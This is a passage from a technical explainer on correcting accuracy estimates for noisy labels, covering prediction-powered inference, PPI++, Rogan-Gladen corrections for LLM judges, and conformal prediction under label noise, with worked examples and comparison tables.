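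The method can also widen the margin of error. For a model with 98% true accuracy and labels that are 5% wrong, it gives a margin of ±2.0 points, while the 500 checked items alone give ±1.2. The labels are wrong more often than the model, so the noisy scores add more variance than they remove. With two classes, independent errors and many noisy labels, the method gives a narrower margin than the checked items alone only if the noise rate is below roughly *a*(1 − *a*), which is about 2% when the model's true accuracy *a* is 98%.

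*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ that determines how much the noisy scores count:

$$\hat a_\lambda=\bar Z+\lambda\,(\bar S_N-\bar S_n)$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the average checked score, and $\bar S_N$ and $\bar S_n$ are the average noisy scores of the unchecked and checked items. A weight of 0 uses only the checked items, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is estimated from the data. For the 98% model it is about a quarter, which reduces the margin to ±1.1 points.

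### How many labels to check, and which ones

The number of labels to check depends on the margin of error the developer wants. For the model with 80% accuracy and a very large supply of noisy labels, the original method requires about 470 checks for a margin of ±2 points and 1,900 for ±1. Using the checked labels alone would require about 1,540 and 6,150. To compare two models, the developer can apply the same method to the difference between the models' scores on each item.

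Experts must check a random sample of items, not just those with suspect labels. Suppose they check only the 2,300 items on which the 80% model disagreed with the label. They find about 400 wrong labels and raise the score from 77% to 81%. The true figure is 80%, because they miss about 100 items on which the model repeated a wrong label. Treating the checked items as a random sample would produce a much larger error. Correcting their labels raises the model's accuracy on them by 17 points, and applying that increase to the whole set would put its accuracy at 94%.

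Experts can still check suspect items more often, as long as they also check some of the others and weight each group's results by its share of the test set. In this example, checking 250 randomly chosen items from the 2,300 disagreements and 250 from the 7,700 agreements would reduce the margin of error from ±2.1 to ±1.7 points.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model to grade another model's answers. Such a judge is a noisy labeller that marks each answer correct or incorrect, and an answer's length or style can affect its verdict. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A model with 50% accuracy then gets an average raw score of 60%, and one with 90% accuracy gets 84%.

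In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to scores from an LLM judge, using human labels to measure the judge's error rates. They tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. For six chatbots, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

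Narrow intervals take more human labels than one of the paper's examples suggests. In that example, which uses the judge described above, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide at a raw score of 30%. But with this judge, a raw score of 30% means the model is never right, so the interval is narrow partly because accuracy cannot fall below zero. At a raw score of 70%, the paper's formula gives an interval about 17 points wide with 200 labels, and narrowing it to 10 points takes about 550.

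Evaluators could instead use those human labels to grade the model's answers directly. Lee and colleagues' analysis shows that, for a judge that recognises correct and wrong answers equally well, the Rogan-Gladen correction can be more precise than direct grading only if the judge is right more than 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers.

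Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples if the checked and unchecked answers come from the same source. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models on Chatbot Arena, using two judges and human votes on 10% of the comparisons. Their 90% intervals had these average widths:

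| Method | Width of the interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the true win rate. The corrected scores were also of little use. The 41 to 49 human votes in each comparison would alone give intervals roughly 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges added nothing to those votes.

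A correction also cannot recover failures that a judge never reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures in a batch of conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions, although it caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% gives no information about the true rate without human data. Measuring the judge's sensitivity makes it possible to put an upper limit on the true rate. If a judge catches 20% of failures and flags none of 1,000 independent conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

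### When the judge's errors change

Developers need fewer labels if they measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model, but this is risky because the rates may differ between models. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from either. It rejects 70% of the first model's wrong answers but only 50% of the second's, perhaps because the second model's are more convincing. The raw scores are 78% and 82%. Correcting both with the first model's rates gives 80% and 87%, which widens the gap between two equally accurate models from 4 percentage points to about 7.

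*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem in real data. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with Mistral Large as the judge. The figures are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
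| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but its raw score was well below Qwen's, and the shared correction widened the gap. On Gemma's answers, the judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09, barely above the 1 expected by chance, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this sum minus 1, so a weak judge magnifies the effect of any mismatch in the error rates. Even PPI++ overestimated Gemma's lead.

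In mathematics, the judge's quality didn't differ clearly between the two models, yet the correction that used the same rates for both still favoured Qwen with apparent confidence. So finding no clear difference in quality isn't enough to justify sharing the rates. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these are low or differ between models.

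A distribution shift can favour either prediction-powered inference or the Rogan-Gladen correction, depending on what changes. With the judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, a model that was 75% accurate on the checked answers also had a raw score of 75% on them, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction. If the questions then get harder and accuracy falls to 50%, the raw score falls only to 60%, and prediction-powered inference with the old checks still gives 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct figure of 50%, because the judge's error rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

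But a shift can also change the judge's behaviour. If the harder questions lead to more convincing wrong answers and the judge now rejects only 60% of them, the raw score rises to 65% and the Rogan-Gladen estimate to 58%. Neither method can detect this change from judge scores alone, so the developer needs human labels collected after the shift.

### Conformal prediction with noisy labels

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each input, instead of one, so that the sets contain the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. The developer scores each held-out calibration item, for example by subtracting from one the probability that the classifier assigns to the item's label, and sets a threshold that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. The set for a new input contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee is an average over inputs like the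 calibration items, so the sets can miss the true label more often for some classes.

Random label errors usually make conformal prediction sets too large. Suppose the sets are meant to contain the true label 90% of the time, but 50 of the 1,000 calibration labels are wrong and the classifier considers all 50 very unlikely. These labels get the highest scores, so the 900 scores within the threshold all come from the 950 correctly labelled items. The sets therefore contain the true label about 95% of the time (900/950). If more than 10% of the labels were wrong in this way, the threshold would have to include some of these unlikely labels, and the sets could become too large to be useful.

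Einbinder, Bates and colleagues observed this effect on CIFAR-10H in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022). They calibrated on one annotator's labels, which differed from the majority vote on about 5% of images. With a coverage target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

Systematic errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 items belong to a rare class, annotators labelled them all as a common one, and the classifier learned to do the same. These 50 items get low scores, so the 900 items within the threshold include only 850 that are correctly labelled. If the prediction sets for the 50 items omit their true label, overall coverage is 85% and coverage of the rare class is zero. Coverage measured against the noisy labels is still 90%, so the developer would not notice the shortfall. In simulations by Einbinder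 and colleagues, coverage also fell below the target when the labels of rare classes were changed to the most common one. They note that this can happen in medicine, where annotators may mark rare abnormal cases as normal.

A developer who knows only an upper limit on the noise rate can still guarantee coverage. A set that contains the observed label misses the true one only if the two differ, so 5% wrong labels can lower coverage by at most five points. Aiming for 95% coverage of the noisy labels therefore guarantees 90% coverage of the true ones, at the cost of larger sets. (Einbinder and colleagues give a similar rule, but their first version has the adjustment in the wrong direction.)

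More detailed knowledge of the noise allows smaller sets. Suppose each label has a probability β of being replaced by a random one of the *K* classes. A random label falls in a set with a probability equal to the set's share of all classes, so

$$\text{noisy coverage}=(1-\beta)\times\text{true coverage}+\beta\times\frac{\text{average set size}}{K}$$

With ten classes, β = 5% and an average of one class per set, 90% true coverage corresponds to 86% noisy coverage, so the developer can choose the threshold that gives 86% noisy coverage. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this kind of correction for labels that a system has randomised to protect privacy, and whose noise distribution is therefore known. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) extends the correction to a full transition matrix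 but not to noise that depends on the input. For thresholds that update as data arrive, *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the excess coverage under uniform noise.

Conformal prediction can also produce sets of probability distributions for items on which annotators disagree. According to *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024), noisy estimates of that disagreement should make the sets larger, but this is not guaranteed.

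Calibrating on a trusted sample avoids these complications. With 500 checked items and a 90% target, actual coverage typically varies by chance by only about 1.3 points.

### Choosing a method

If experts can check several hundred random items, PPI++ is usually the best choice for estimating accuracy, because it allows for shared errors and relies on the checked labels when the noisy ones are poor. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when new human labels are unavailable and there is good evidence that the old error rates still apply.

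| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy ± ε | An upper limit on the noise rate | Nothing about which items are mislabelled | A range, often too wide to compare good models |
| Rogan-Gladen | The noise rate, or a judge's sensitivity and specificity | These rates apply to the model and data under test | An estimate that remains valid if only the true accuracy changes, but is unstable when labels are poor |
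| Checked labels alone | A random trusted sample | The checks are correct | An unbiased estimate with a wide interval |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random trusted sample and many noisy labels | The checks are correct and both samples come from the same source | An unbiased estimate, more precise than checked labels alone only if the noisy labels are good enough |
| PPI++ | The same | The same | In large samples, at least as precise as checked labels alone |
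| Conformal prediction on noisy labels | A noisy calibration set | Wrong labels look less likely to the classifier than true ones | Sets that usually exceed the target coverage and are larger than necessary |
| Conformal prediction with a noise correction | A noisy calibration set and the transition matrix | Errors depend only on the true class | Coverage close to the target with smaller sets |
| Conformal prediction on a trusted sample | A few hundred checked items | The checks are correct and new inputs resemble the sample | The target coverage of true labels, on average |
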